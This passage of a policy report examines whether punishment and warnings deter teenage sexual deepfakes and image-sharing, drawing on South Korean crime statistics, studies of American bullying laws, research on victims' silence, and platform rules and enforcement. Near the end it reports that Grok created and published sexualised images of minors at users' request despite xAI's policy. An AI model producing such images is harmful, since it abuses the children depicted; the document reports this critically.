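The invented figures below show four ways for the count to fall from 1,600 to 1,200.

| | Offences | Share reported | Found by police | Recorded |
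|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 10% | 600 | 1,600 |
| Next year, if fewer people offend | 6,000 | 10% | 600 | 1,200 |
| Next year, if fewer victims report | 10,000 | 6% | 600 | 1,200 |
| Next year, if police search less | 10,000 | 10% | 200 | 1,200 |
| Next year, if offending rises but reporting halves | 12,000 | 5% | 600 | 1,200 |

Both reporting and police work changed in South Korea. 백 and 박 observe that the declaration of martial law in December 2024, the president's impeachment and the change of government drew public attention away from deepfakes, which may have made victims less likely to come forward. The police had announced that their latest crackdown would concentrate on deepfakes and other AI crimes, but by June 2026 they described their main targets as illegal websites on foreign servers and the distribution of abuse material on foreign platforms. Officers working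 on those targets may find fewer pupils who use nudify tools.

There is also some evidence that the fall was real. The total number of online sexual offences hardly changed between the two crackdowns (4,413 and 4,411), so victims didn't stop reporting in general. The police opened 243 per cent more undercover investigations than the year before, which doesn't suggest that they were making less effort. Yet deepfake cases fell while recorded illegal filming rose from 857 to 1,115 and cases involving other illegal sexual videos rose from 490 to 814. A successful campaign against deepfakes would produce this pattern, but so would some offenders switching to another kind of abuse, or officers starting to record similar cases under a different law.

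Another set of figures suggests the opposite. The Korea Communications Standards Commission, which reviews illegal online content, counts the sexual deepfakes submitted to it. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives the numbers since 2021. The police figures in the table are from 백 and 박 up to 2024 and count reports, while the later ones count offences recorded under the wider law.

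| Year | Police figures | Videos submitted for review |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 160 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 180 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 964 (to 25 October) | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 1,603 (January to October) | 15,808 |
| 2026 | 1,176 (January to October) | 17,378 (January to August) |

In the first eight months of 2026, the commission received about 2,170 videos a month, 65 per cent more than the monthly average for 2025, while the police were recording fewer offenders.

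The regulator's count is no better as a measure of what pupils do. It includes fakes of celebrities and videos made abroad, and may count one fake many times if it is copied to 50 websites. A crackdown can also raise the count, because some submissions come from the police, who asked the commission to remove or block 36,135 illegal videos of all kinds during the crackdown that ended in October 2025. The two trends are compatible if fewer Koreans were making deepfakes but those who did made more, or if most of the increase came from overseas, although they are equally compatible with no deterrence.

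Figures on victims who seek help have similar limits. Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reports that 3,052 people aged 19 or under asked the national support centre for help in 2025, up from 111 in 2018, when it opened. These figures cover every type of digital sex crime. More young people now know about the centre, and in 2025 the government expanded it and gave all such services a single telephone number, so some of the rise is a sign that the response is working.

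The crackdown may have reduced deepfake offences somewhat in 2026, but it probably did not bring them back to their level before the scandal. The police still recorded nearly four a day that year, against 1.85 reports a day in early 2024, although the law now covers more acts. Any deterrent effect appeared in the second year, after thousands of arrests, rather than straight after the notices to schools or the longer sentences. That delay fits the evidence that people learn about risk from what happens to those around them, but victims, journalists and the police may also have slowly lost interest.

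### Data that would settle the question

The simplest improvement would be an anonymous survey asking pupils every year whether they have made or shared a sexual deepfake of somebody in the past 12 months, and how likely they think they are to get caught. If the police are right, the share who say they have done so should fall and the perceived risk of getting caught should rise. Pupils might become less willing to admit to an offence as the penalties grow, so the survey should also ask whether anyone has made a fake of them, which they have less reason to hide.

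Asking victims whether they told the police would show what share of them reported it. In its 2024 survey, the ministry asked pupils whether they had been victims, but not whether those who had been told the police. It also asked pupils whom they would tell if it happened, and 69.1 per cent said the police. The gap between 73,000 possible victims and 964 reports suggests that these answers are a very poor guide to what victims did.

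The police could publish the date of each offence as well as the date of the report. If most of the reports in September 2024 concerned pictures made before August, the surge was a backlog of older cases. The police could also count cases that victims reported separately from cases that officers discovered, to show how much of any change came from police work.

South Korea's age limit offers a way to test the effect of the criminal penalties themselves, much like the American studies of people turning 18. Children under 14 are exempt, so a longer prison sentence might frighten a 14-year-old but not a 13-year-old who knows about the exemption. If the new law deterred older pupils, under-14s should make up a growing share of teenage suspects. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes* reports that their share fell instead, from 94 of 463 (20 per cent) between January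 and November 2024 to 72 of 669 (11 per cent) in the crackdown from August 2024 to March 2025. This is only weak evidence that the law didn't deter older pupils, because the two periods overlap, many 13-year-olds may not know about the exemption, and the police may have moved on to older offenders on Telegram. Researchers could test this properly with exact ages and offence dates.

### American laws against bullying

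Studies of American anti-bullying laws have better data, because they mostly use an anonymous national survey of high school pupils that covers both reported and unreported bullying. But the laws are a weaker test of deterrence. They mostly require school districts to write a policy, define bullying, investigate complaints and train staff. Pupils may never hear of these laws, and the penalties are usually no worse than the school's own punishments.

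Mark Hatzenbuehler and colleagues (2015), in *Associations Between Antibullying Policies and Bullying in 25 States*, compared the answers of about 63,600 pupils in 2011 with their states' laws. Where a state's law included at least one element that the federal education department recommends, pupils had 24 per cent lower odds of being bullied and 20 per cent lower odds of being cyberbullied. If 16 pupils in 100 would otherwise have been cyberbullied, that is a reduction to about 13.

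The study compared states at a single point in time, so it can't show that the laws came before the lower rates, let alone caused them. Nearly every state had some anti-bullying law by 2011, so there were few states without one to compare against. Three elements of the laws were associated with less bullying and less cyberbullying: a statement of where the law applies, a description of the banned behaviour, and a duty on districts to adopt their own policies. Consequences for bullies were not among the elements associated with lower rates of both.

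Joseph Sabia and Brittany Bass (2017) used a stronger design in *Do anti-bullying laws work?*. They compared changes over time in states that passed a law with changes in states that hadn't yet done so, which controls for lasting differences between states. Anti-bullying laws in general had little effect, but where the law required districts to adopt strong, comprehensive policies, bullying fell by 8 to 12 per cent and school violence by 7 to 13 per cent.

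Daniel Rees, Sabia and Gokhan Kumpas used a similar method and data from 2009 to 2017 in *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors Among Teenagers* (2022). They found that the laws reduced bullying, depression and suicidal thoughts, with the largest effects among girls and among pupils who were gay, lesbian, bisexual or unsure of their sexuality. The suicide rate of girls aged 14 to 18 fell by 13 to 16 per cent. That seems a large fall for laws that reduce bullying only modestly, though the researchers found no sign that it had begun before the laws took effect.

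These studies provide less evidence about cyberbullying than about bullying at school. The national survey has included electronic bullying only since 2011, when most states had already passed laws, so researchers can compare cyberbullying before and after a law in only a few states. None of the studies measured sexting, non-consensual sharing or deepfakes.

Even an anonymous survey can mislead just after a law changes. Marizen Ramirez and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Iowa's anti-bullying law*, examined surveys of pupils from 2005, 2008 and 2010, before and after the state passed its law in 2007. The odds of being bullied rose at first and then fell. The researchers suspected that the early rise was not a real increase and that the law had made pupils quicker to recognise and report bullying. Cyberbullying did not follow the same pattern. Over the whole period, pupils became more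 likely to say that a teacher or another adult stepped in when bullying happened. A law can bring about this change by giving adults duties, even if no pupil has read it.

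## Can warnings about punishment do harm?

Warnings about punishment probably discourage some victims of image-based abuse from asking for help, especially those who first sent the picture themselves. Fear of the police is a fairly common reason for staying silent, though far less common than embarrassment or fear of parents. Nobody has measured how much of this fear comes from warnings. Supporters of criminal penalties mostly argue for an offence that victims can rely on, and schools can teach pupils about that offence without threatening those who send pictures of themselves.

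### Victims who stay silent

The most detailed account of how a warning could silence a victim comes from Nova Scotia. *Young People Just Resolve It in Their Own Group* (Dodge and Lockhart, 2021) draws on 2017 interviews with ten teenagers aged 14 to 17 and a later survey of 81 adults who work with young people, such as teachers, youth workers and coaches. The teenagers said they would usually deal with non-consensual sharing among themselves. They expected adults to overreact, blame the victim or get somebody charged.

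Avery, who was 17, described an assembly at which a police officer and a social worker said that sending a nude of yourself counts as distributing child pornography. She was "pretty sure" that half the audience had sent one, and imagined them keeping quiet in case the officer arrested them in the gym. If one of those pupils later found that an ex-boyfriend had shared a nude she had sent him, she might well think that reporting him meant confessing to a crime.

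Some victims want to protect the offender. Aaron, 16, had a friend who was photographed without her consent while having sex, and the picture was then shared. She didn't report it because she didn't want anyone to get into trouble. Aaron thought she was too trusting.

Her decision points to a problem for deterrence, because a harsher penalty can make punishment less likely. Suppose 10 per cent of victims report the offence and a third of reports lead to punishment, so an offender has a 3.3 per cent chance of being punished. If a harsher penalty persuades three in ten of the victims who would have reported to keep quiet, that chance falls to 2.3 per cent. The penalty would then have to seem more than 40 per cent worse to keep the expected punishment the same.

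Friends can sometimes deal with the sharing of a picture among themselves. Feara, 17, said that if someone shared a friend's picture, she would tell that person the friend had consented to show it only to them. But Avery had seen "just fighting and name-calling", which went on until someone left the school or the row died down, and then started again two months later.

Ten interviews are enough to find a common reason for silence, but not to estimate how common it is. If a quarter of teenagers held some view, ten chosen at random would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one who did. But if five of the ten held it, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. These ten were volunteers, and Dodge and Lockhart didn't ask them whether they had been victims. The adults' answers partly make up for this, although they are second-hand.

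A much larger American study did question victims. Mitchell, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, recruited 6,204 people aged 18 to 28 through Facebook and Instagram in 2023 and 2024 and asked about abuse before they turned 18. Their broad definition of abuse included being pressured to send pictures, and sending them, even willingly, to someone at least five years older. Victims had told nobody about 2,522 incidents, 61 per cent of those for which they answered the question about telling someone. They could give more than one reason for not telling.

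| Reason for telling nobody | All 2,522 incidents | 277 incidents of non-consensual sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Might get in trouble with family | 54% | 64% |
| Too embarrassed | 53% | 69% |
| Could handle it alone | 45% | 42% |
| Might lose phone or other technology | 42% | 44% |
| Nobody could help | 39% | 52% |
| No big deal | 37% | 22% |
| Might get in trouble with the police | 20% | 25% |

On these figures, removing the fear of the police would have raised the share of incidents that victims disclosed from 39 to at most 51 per cent. That upper limit assumes that every victim who mentioned the police would otherwise have told someone. The real gain would be smaller, because many of them presumably also feared their parents or felt ashamed.

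The study doesn't show where the fear came from. Victims may have heard a threatening talk, seen a news story or worked out the risk for themselves. They were also recalling decisions made up to a decade earlier. Mitchell and colleagues recruited people who had sent sexual pictures or been asked for them, so the percentages may not hold for American teenagers in general.

A more recent survey of children themselves found less fear of the police, but the finding is based on very few children. Of the 9-to-17-year-olds Thorn surveyed in late 2025 who had told nobody about an online sexual interaction, such as a request for a nude, 13 per cent (about seven children) had worried about the police getting involved. The most common concern was embarrassment and fear of judgement, at 45 per cent. In Britain, Jessica Ringrose of University College London likewise found that girls who had received unwanted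 sexual images rarely wanted to talk about it, partly because they feared blame (University of Kent's *Young peoples’ rates of reporting online sexual harassment and abuse ‘shockingly low’*).

The earlier suggestion that lessons should warn pupils about their parents finding out, rather than about prison, has a drawback. The warning may be a better deterrent for a boy thinking of forwarding a picture, but the girl in the picture hears it too, and victims most often say they stay silent because they fear their parents finding out. A teacher would need to make clear whose parents would be told, and what they would be told.

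The only direct evidence linking beliefs about the law to reluctance to seek help is the Canadian survey, in which teenagers who thought consensual sexting was illegal were less likely to seek it. The Australian police talk described earlier seems to point the opposite way, since it raised pupils' willingness to go to the police by 0.4 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. However, the average can rise even if a talk harms a minority. Suppose 10 pupils in 100 have sent a nude, and a talk makes them two points less willing to report abuse while making the other 90 more willing by 0.7 points. The average would still rise by 0.4, although the pupils most likely to need help had become less willing to ask for it.

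In South Korea, reports of sexual deepfakes rose ninefold during weeks of publicity about arrests and expulsions, so publicity about punishment evidently doesn't stop every victim from reporting. But those victims had no offence of their own to admit, because somebody else had made the picture, usually from an ordinary photo. Fear of self-incrimination should therefore matter much less for deepfakes than for real pictures that the victim took and sent.

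### Blaming the person in the picture

A warning aimed at people who send nudes can also suggest that they are responsible for whatever happens to the images. In the British film *Exposed*, one of the campaigns in Döring's review, a girl says that her boyfriend shouldn't have sent her pictures on and is told, "Stop blaming everyone else. You sent 'em first." Johnson and colleagues cite this exchange and count three of the ten campaigns as containing victim-blaming of this kind.

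Such a message resembles the excuses people make for sharing pictures. Johnson and colleagues measured moral disengagement partly with the statement that when a girl's pictures get shared, "it shows other girls the risks of sending sexts". A boy who has seen *Exposed* could almost take that for the official view, though the survey can't show whether any lesson taught young people to think so.

Lessons that cover sending sexts but leave out sharing them now seem to be a minority, at least in Canada. In the 2017 survey by Johnson and colleagues, 39 per cent of 16-to-20-year-olds had had a lesson on both sending and sharing, 10 per cent had had one only on sending, and 4 per cent had had one only on sharing.

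According to Thorn's figures, young people have become less likely to blame the victim since 2019, and teenagers are about as likely to do so as younger children. In 2025, 23 per cent of teenagers and 21 per cent of 9-to-12-year-olds blamed a leaked nude entirely on the person in it. Teenagers have presumably heard more talks about sexting, so if those talks did a lot to spread blame, one might expect a wider gap. But teenagers differ from younger children in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the talks aren't the main cause of victim-blaming.

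Warning someone that a picture may leak doesn't blame her if it does, but a legal warning also tells her that she is an offender. A talk that treats all senders as lawbreakers is most unfair to those who sent a picture under pressure, because they are the most likely to need an adult's help. MediaSmarts, in its guidance on responding to sexting, cites an American study in which 32 per cent of students who had been pressured into sending a picture said it had caused them problems, compared with 8 per cent of those who had sent one willingly.

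Advice on safer sexting has the same fault, to a lesser degree. Johnson and colleagues see some merit in telling teenagers to leave their faces out of pictures, but object that this advice still makes the sender responsible for preventing the abuse.

MediaSmarts also cites the Strassberg study as evidence that teenagers who know the legal consequences sext more, but the study's published figures don't show this, as explained earlier.

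### When the law charges a couple

Prosecutors have occasionally carried out the threat. In 2015, a girl and her boyfriend in North Carolina, both 16, sent each other nude pictures. According to a 2019 blog post by Screenagers, an American project on young people and screens, police arrested both, and they faced multiple felony counts of sexual exploitation of a minor. The state charged them as adults, although the pictures were criminal only because the couple were minors. If convicted, they could have spent four to ten years in prison and would have had to register as sex offenders. Both accepted plea bargains that reduced the charges to misdemeanours.

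Like about half of US states, North Carolina had no separate sexting law at the time of the post. According to Screenagers, the couple would probably have faced something like a misdemeanour in Arizona, Florida or Arkansas. The argument for such laws is that child pornography offences exist to punish adults who exploit children. If prosecutors have nothing else, they must either bring a charge that could ruin a teenager's life or do nothing, even when one teenager has seriously hurt another. A lighter offence gives them an option in between, as does diversion.

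Dodge's study of Canadian cases describes a 2014 case in British Columbia in which the judge called the stigma of a child pornography label "totally disproportionate". Three 14-year-old boys had exchanged intimate pictures of girls aged 13 to 15 without the girls' consent. Prosecutors first charged the boys with distributing child pornography, and news reports referred to a "child pornography ring". The boys eventually pleaded guilty to criminal harassment.

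A lighter offence would probably deter almost as well. In Eaton's survey of adults who had shared someone's image, nearly as many said they might have stopped if they had known it was a minor offence as said so about a felony. But a lighter offence may bring more teenagers into court, because a prosecutor who would never charge a couple with a felony might be willing to charge them with a misdemeanour. A girl who has sent a nude would also still be told that she has broken the law. For consensual pictures, an exemption like Canada's avoids both problems. A lighter offence makes more sense for someone who passes the picture on.

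Changing the law doesn't always change what officials do or tell teenagers. Canada created a separate offence of sharing intimate images in 2014, yet in 2018 two Quebec boys aged 12 and 14 pleaded guilty to child pornography offences for sharing pictures of female classmates. Dodge found no Canadian conviction for consensual sexting that stayed private, although many cases never reach the legal databases. She also interviewed staff at CyberScan, a Nova Scotia government unit that deals with cyberbullying and non-consensual sharing. One told her that a girl under 18 who photographs herself has "just made child pornography". The official also said police wouldn't charge a girl for sharing a video with her boyfriend, but "we wouldn't bring that up with the youth". Pupils who have seen such couples go uncharged may not believe the threat, but a girl who is already frightened may well believe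 it.

### Why victims need the criminal law

Even if warnings can do harm, there is still a case for keeping it illegal to share or fake images. The American law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks made the best-known argument for a specific crime in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014). They argued that most victims can't afford to sue, that offenders without money have little to fear from a lawsuit, and that only a criminal law makes clear how serious the harm is. On this view, people take leniency as a sign of tolerance. The girls at Westfield High School, for example, could reasonably conclude from one boy's temporary suspension that the school thought the harm was minor.

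A Canadian court put the point more strongly in the case of C.N.T., who had pressed a girl for sexual pictures by saying he wouldn't be her boyfriend otherwise. He pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography. Although the victims had suffered no physical injury, the judge called such offences "psychological time bombs" and said that "no one who commits this sort of crime can claim ignorance" (Mondaq's *Criminal consequences of student sexting*).

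An offence also gives the police grounds to act. In June 2026, two boys faced charges over AI-made images of girls at an Edmonton school (The Canadian Press, *Boys charged after exploitative images of girls at Edmonton school*, 2026). A month later, a North Carolina teenager accused of using AI to make sexual images of girls was facing multiple sexual exploitation charges (Littlehales, *Teen boy used AI to create sexually explicit images of their daughters*, 2026). If no offence had covered these pictures, the families would have had to rely on the schools or on a lawsuit. Oddly, though, North Carolina used the same kind of charge against a couple who had harmed nobody.

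Dodge and Lockhart accept part of this argument. They expect criminal law to deter some sharing and to give some victims what they want. But they object that most young victims mainly want the picture deleted and the bullying stopped, and that a trial is a slow way to get either. The law can help with deletion, since Canadian judges can order intimate images removed from the internet. A victim will ask for such an order only if she knows it is available and isn't afraid to come forward.

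The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Citron and Franks argued for a criminal offence, mainly with adults in mind, while Dodge and Lockhart object chiefly to what adults tell teenagers about the law and to prosecution as the usual response. A country can punish people who share or fake images, exempt couples who exchange them privately, and tell pupils plainly which acts are illegal. The two sides still disagree about victims like Aaron's friend, who would ask for help only if she could be sure it wouldn't lead to a prosecution.

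### Presenting the law as help

Some Canadian organisations already do roughly what Johnson and colleagues recommend, and present the law as help for victims instead of a threat. Kids Help Phone's *Sexting and the law in Canada* says "the law is there to protect people", and explains that a 2026 act extended the intimate-image offence to sexual deepfakes. TeachingSexualHealth.ca, an Alberta website, tells teenagers that they won't face charges for taking nudes of themselves or for sharing them privately and consensually with someone close in age. It then lists what is illegal, including sharing other people's pictures and threatening to do so.

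Dodge and Lockhart would go further and give victims more control over what happens after they ask for help. They favour anonymous helplines, and responses in which the offender acknowledges the harm and makes amends without a trial. Because many teenagers will turn to a friend first whatever adults do, they also want schools to teach pupils how to support a victim and get a picture deleted.

No published trial seems to have compared presenting the law as help with presenting it as a threat. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning classes to one version or the other, then describing a girl whose boyfriend has passed round a nude she sent him and asking pupils whether they would tell an adult if they were her. If 40 per cent said yes after the threat and 50 per cent after the offer of help, a trial that assigned pupils individually would need about 390 in each group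 for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole classes would take perhaps twice as many. Pupils' answers wouldn't prove what they would do in real life, but they would show whether the wording matters. The researchers should also ask how willing pupils are to share a picture, in case the gentler version deters less.

A reassuring message also has to be true. Alberta's promise rests on the exception in *R v Sharpe*, but it is slightly too firm, because Canadian courts have never ruled specifically on an ordinary teenage couple exchanging nudes. CyberScan's staff believed that provincial law obliged them to report every such picture to the police, so they couldn't offer a victim purely informal help even if she asked for it. In England, where the exchange itself is illegal, a teacher can honestly say only that the police often take no formal action, which may not be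 enough to persuade a 14-year-old to show the teacher her phone.

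## Which policies depend on users knowing the rules?

AI companies, platforms, schools and lawmakers all have rules against nonconsensual sexual images. A rule that relies on users to obey it prevents abuse only if they know about it and have a reason to comply. Few people read terms of service, although most teenagers could probably guess the main rule. The rules are more useful after abuse has happened, when a company, school or court needs grounds to act.

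### Four kinds of rule

AI companies forbid users to make such images at all. SpaceXSI, which succeeded xAI and runs the chatbot Grok, prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November, prohibit "non-consensual intimate content". Anyone who breaks these rules can lose access to the service, even if they never share the image.

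Platforms' rules also cover cyberbullying by text. Snap's *Harassment and Bullying* policy for Snapchat (2026) prohibits insults and rumours as well as "humiliating imagery of another person", including images made with AI. Snap's *Community Guidelines* are part of each user's agreement with the company and ask people to check that they are old enough to join. The minimum age on most platforms is 13.

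A school might ban phones during the day and forbid pupils to make AI images of one another. It can punish unkindness that isn't a crime, and pupils know the adults who enforce its rules. But the phone ban doesn't apply at home, where a boy can make a fake image in minutes.

The criminal offence in the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is narrower than the companies' rules. If the person shown is under 18, it is a crime to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of them online with intent to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade" them, or to arouse anyone sexually. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A fake counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture. For images of adults, the maximum is two years, and prosecutors can prove either that the offender intended harm or that the image caused it.

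The offence requires publishing a picture online, so it apparently doesn't cover showing someone a picture on a phone, which is what nearly all the sharers in Said and McNealey's survey had done. The Act doesn't define "publish", so courts may have to decide whether a message to two friends counts. If a boy says he only wanted to make his friends laugh, prosecutors must show that he meant to humiliate the girl in the picture, though he may well have wanted them to laugh at her humiliation. When a picture is explicit enough to count as child pornography, an older law with heavier penalties applies instead. A lesson that mentioned only the three-year maximum could therefore understate the penalty.

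Other parts of the Act are easier to teach. A girl who sends her boyfriend a nude hasn't agreed to let him publish it, and the new offence doesn't apply to people who publish pictures of themselves.

### Does anyone read the rules?

In the best-known experiment, reported in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 543 undergraduates signed up to a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Seventy-four per cent skipped its privacy policy. Participants couldn't skip the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but half spent 14 seconds or less on the page. Ninety-three per cent agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed clauses that let NameDrop share their data with the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

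Older people did much the same. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment in June 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over (*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, 2022). This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83 per cent agreed.

The participants thought they were evaluating a new site, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a service they planned to use. But people seem no more careful in ordinary life. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study that tracked more than 48,000 users of software companies' websites in 2007 and found that fewer than one in 500 opened the terms of service. People also claim in surveys to read much more than they do. In a 2019 report, 65 per cent of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, but 78 per cent of the older NameDrop participants skipped the site's policy.

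None of these studies tracked anyone under 18, but a 13-year-old joining Snapchat probably wouldn't read more than an adult would.

However, the clauses in the experiment, such as the one about a kidney, were deliberately surprising, while most people would expect a platform to ban stolen nudes and sexual images of classmates even if they hadn't read its terms. Since most teenagers know or guess that making a deepfake nude of a minor is illegal, they would presumably expect an AI company to forbid it too. Teenagers who skip the terms are more likely to miss the details, such as whether a fake they keep to themselves breaks the rules.

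Showing people a short rule directly helps. In a 2013 experiment, nearly 80 per cent of people given only a link to a policy agreed to it without opening the link. Those shown the 451-word text spent almost a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it. This fits the Reddit experiment described earlier, in which a notice at the top of a discussion improved newcomers' behaviour.

### Could a 13-year-old understand them?

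Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, examined the terms of six video-sharing platforms in *Many adults would struggle to understand video-sharing platforms' rules* (2023). Snapchat's terms ran to 4,903 words and would have taken an adult about 20 minutes to read. At that speed, someone who spent 14 seconds on them would read about 60 words. People without a high-school education were likely to understand only TikTok's terms, and even those were too difficult for the youngest users TikTok allows.

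Platforms also publish community guidelines, which are meant to be simpler. Snapchat's took four minutes to read, the shortest time of the six sets, but they were also the hardest and would probably have required a university education to understand. Ofcom measured difficulty with a formula based on word and sentence length, which can't show whether a teenager would grasp the main point. Snap has since revised its rules.

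A short rule can still be unclear to a 13-year-old. A boy with a classmate's photo can easily see that a rule against "undressing or nudifying real persons" applies to him because it describes what the user does, but to understand a rule against "non-consensual intimate content", he has to know what counts as consent and as intimate. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, examined seven services between February and May 2026, including Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram and X. None defined consent, and the rules were hard to find inside the apps.

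Harlan and colleagues also found that the wording used by Meta, X and Snap suggests that a nude image breaks the rules only if someone posted it for revenge or harassment. A boy who considers his fake nude of someone a joke could wrongly conclude that the rules allow it.

The minimum age is much easier to understand, but children can get round it by entering a false date of birth. Ofcom was concerned in 2026 that sites were not enforcing their minimum ages effectively, according to the BBC's *TikTok and YouTube 'not safe enough' for kids, says Ofcom*. A 12-year-old who lied to join may also hesitate to report abuse if she thinks the platform will close her account.

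### Are the rules enforced?

Companies enforce these rules on a large scale, but their figures don't show how likely an offender is to be caught. The table combines figures from Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) and X's *Global Transparency Report* with those that Harlan and colleagues collected.

| Platform and period | Type of abuse | Reports | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, July to December 2025 | Harassment and bullying | 4,538,512 | 622,465 enforcement actions |
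| Snapchat, July to December 2025 | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,736,669 | 819,339 enforcement actions |
| X, July to December 2024 | Non-consensual nudity | 76,392 | 51,449 accounts suspended |
| Reddit, January to June 2025 | Non-consensual intimate images | 137,536 | Action in 49.7% of cases |

Snap took about 14 enforcement actions for every 100 reports of bullying. (The 9.1 per cent in its own table is bullying's share of all enforcement actions.) Some reports are mistaken or malicious, and several may concern the same message, so Snap may act on genuine bullying more often than this. But the figures exclude unreported bullying. If targets report one abusive message in ten and Snap acts on 14 per cent of those reports, the chance that it acts against the sender is 1.4 per cent per message.

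That is still about five times the one-in-360 chance, estimated earlier, that students who shared intimate images would be officially punished, though the acts and penalties are very different. Snap was also far quicker than a court, taking a median of about one minute to act on a report of bullying.

The penalty is the weak point. Snap says it disables accounts it finds engaged in serious bullying, but many enforcement actions may only remove a message. Losing an account with years of friends and photos on it might worry a 14-year-old more than a distant court date, unless he can open another. Harlan and colleagues found that none of the seven platforms explained how it would deal with offenders who come back under a new account. Most also don't tell the person who reported an image whether they suspended whoever posted it. Other pupils are even less likely to find out, so the punishment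 does little to make them think they would be punished too.

Snap's enforcement of its bullying rule depends almost entirely on user reports. About 98 per cent of its actions against bullying followed a report, and the rest followed automated detection. In a 2025 version of its guidelines, Snap acknowledged that it doesn't proactively review all content and can't guarantee that users will comply.

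Companies also refer cases of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes reports to the police. Snap disabled 245,643 accounts and made 397,402 referrals in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 referrals in the first half of 2026. These figures include adults who exploit children, and OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that several referrals can concern the same user or image. The figures don't show how many teenagers had faked or forwarded a picture of a classmate.

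Schools are better placed to make punishment visible, but most American students doubt that their school is good at catching people who share deepfakes. The best evidence for written school rules still comes from studies of American anti-bullying laws. These studies can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the duties the laws gave staff.

Federal prosecutions appear to be rare so far, which gives teenagers little reason to expect one. LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*, an article on a technology news site, dates the first conviction to April 2026, 11 months after the Act passed. The offender, from Ohio, had used AI to make and distribute images.

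### What a rule can do when nobody has read it

A company can close a user's account for breaking a rule he never read. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, for example, people accept the company's policies by using its products. A school with a written rule can likewise discipline a pupil without first arguing about whether he did anything wrong.

Enforcing the rule can also prevent further abuse without deterring anybody. Closing an account that has posted 50 fakes may prevent more, at least until the owner opens another account. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had removed more than 344,000 adverts for nudify apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026. It also sent legal letters to 46 companies that had advertised such apps. Meta applies this rule to advertisers, so it can work without teenagers having to obey it. A teenager who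 never sees the advert may never find the app, whatever he knows about the law.

Victims need the criminal offence for a similar reason. The word "knowingly" in the Act refers to publishing the image, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the offender knew it was a crime. Courts must order anyone they convict to compensate the victim and to forfeit property used in the offence, which could include a phone. But victims can get this compensation only if prosecutors bring a case and win. According to LeoDex, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or distributed them.

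Rules also determine who is responsible for abuse. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, tells them "You are responsible" for ensuring that their users obey the law. This gives developers a reason to add safeguards, since OpenAI can cut off their access if they don't. Making a 14-year-old user responsible doesn't have this effect, because he can't change how the product works.

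A company can also break its own rule. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited pornographic likenesses of real people and the sexualisation of children. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had nevertheless created and published sexualised images of minors at users' request. The policy gave xAI grounds to punish those users but didn't prevent Grok from producing the images.

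### Should the user alone be responsible?

Elon Musk, who owns X, argued that users were legally responsible for illegal images they asked Grok to make, according to Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable*. X's safety team warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Musk replied to an X user called DogeDesigner, who compared criticism of Grok to "blaming a pen for writing something bad", Ars Technica reported.

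This view has some merit. Image editors have many lawful uses, including some that involve nudity, such as medical illustration and art. A boy who uploads a classmate's photo has chosen his victim, and the ease of using the software doesn't excuse him. Holding him responsible also leaves others free to use the same tool.

Supporters of this view can also point to the mistakes that filters make. Between October and December 2025, Meta's users appealed against 894,000 decisions about adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored the content in 750,000 (84 per cent) of those cases. People are more likely to appeal when they think they are in the right, so the error rate across all Meta's decisions must be lower. Snap seems to make fewer mistakes when it locks accounts over child sexual exploitation, as it reversed about 6 per cent of the decisions that users appealed.

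FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that the US Constitution protects most sexual content involving adults, whether or not AI made it, and that governments will suppress legitimate speech if they treat every technological failure as a reason for new powers. But it doesn't want to leave prevention to users. It expects public pressure, reputational damage and the threat of lawsuits to push xAI into improving its safeguards.

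The comparison with a pen is weak because a pen can't draw a realistic nude for someone who can't draw, and its manufacturer never learns what the owner wants to write. An AI company's system receives the request and produces the picture. Salvaggio (*Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco*, 2026) blames Musk and notes that anyone could see the images in the replies on Grok's own profile. Both sides are also wrong if they assume only one party can be to blame, because a court can punish the boy and hold the company liable for the same image.

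Warning the user may not be the best way to protect his classmate, even if he deserves all the blame. Musk's argument is about who should be held responsible for harm after it happens. It also suits adults better than children, who can join most platforms at 13, years before their impulse control is fully developed.

Some acts leave more to the user's own choices than others. No company can stop a boy from holding up his phone to show his friends a picture, and software may not recognise an insult that only one class would understand. In those cases, the pupil's own restraint and other pupils' willingness to report him matter most. But the company behind a mainstream AI tool can refuse to make a fake picture, even if the user has never read its policy.

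## Can safeguards built into tools prevent what penalties do not?

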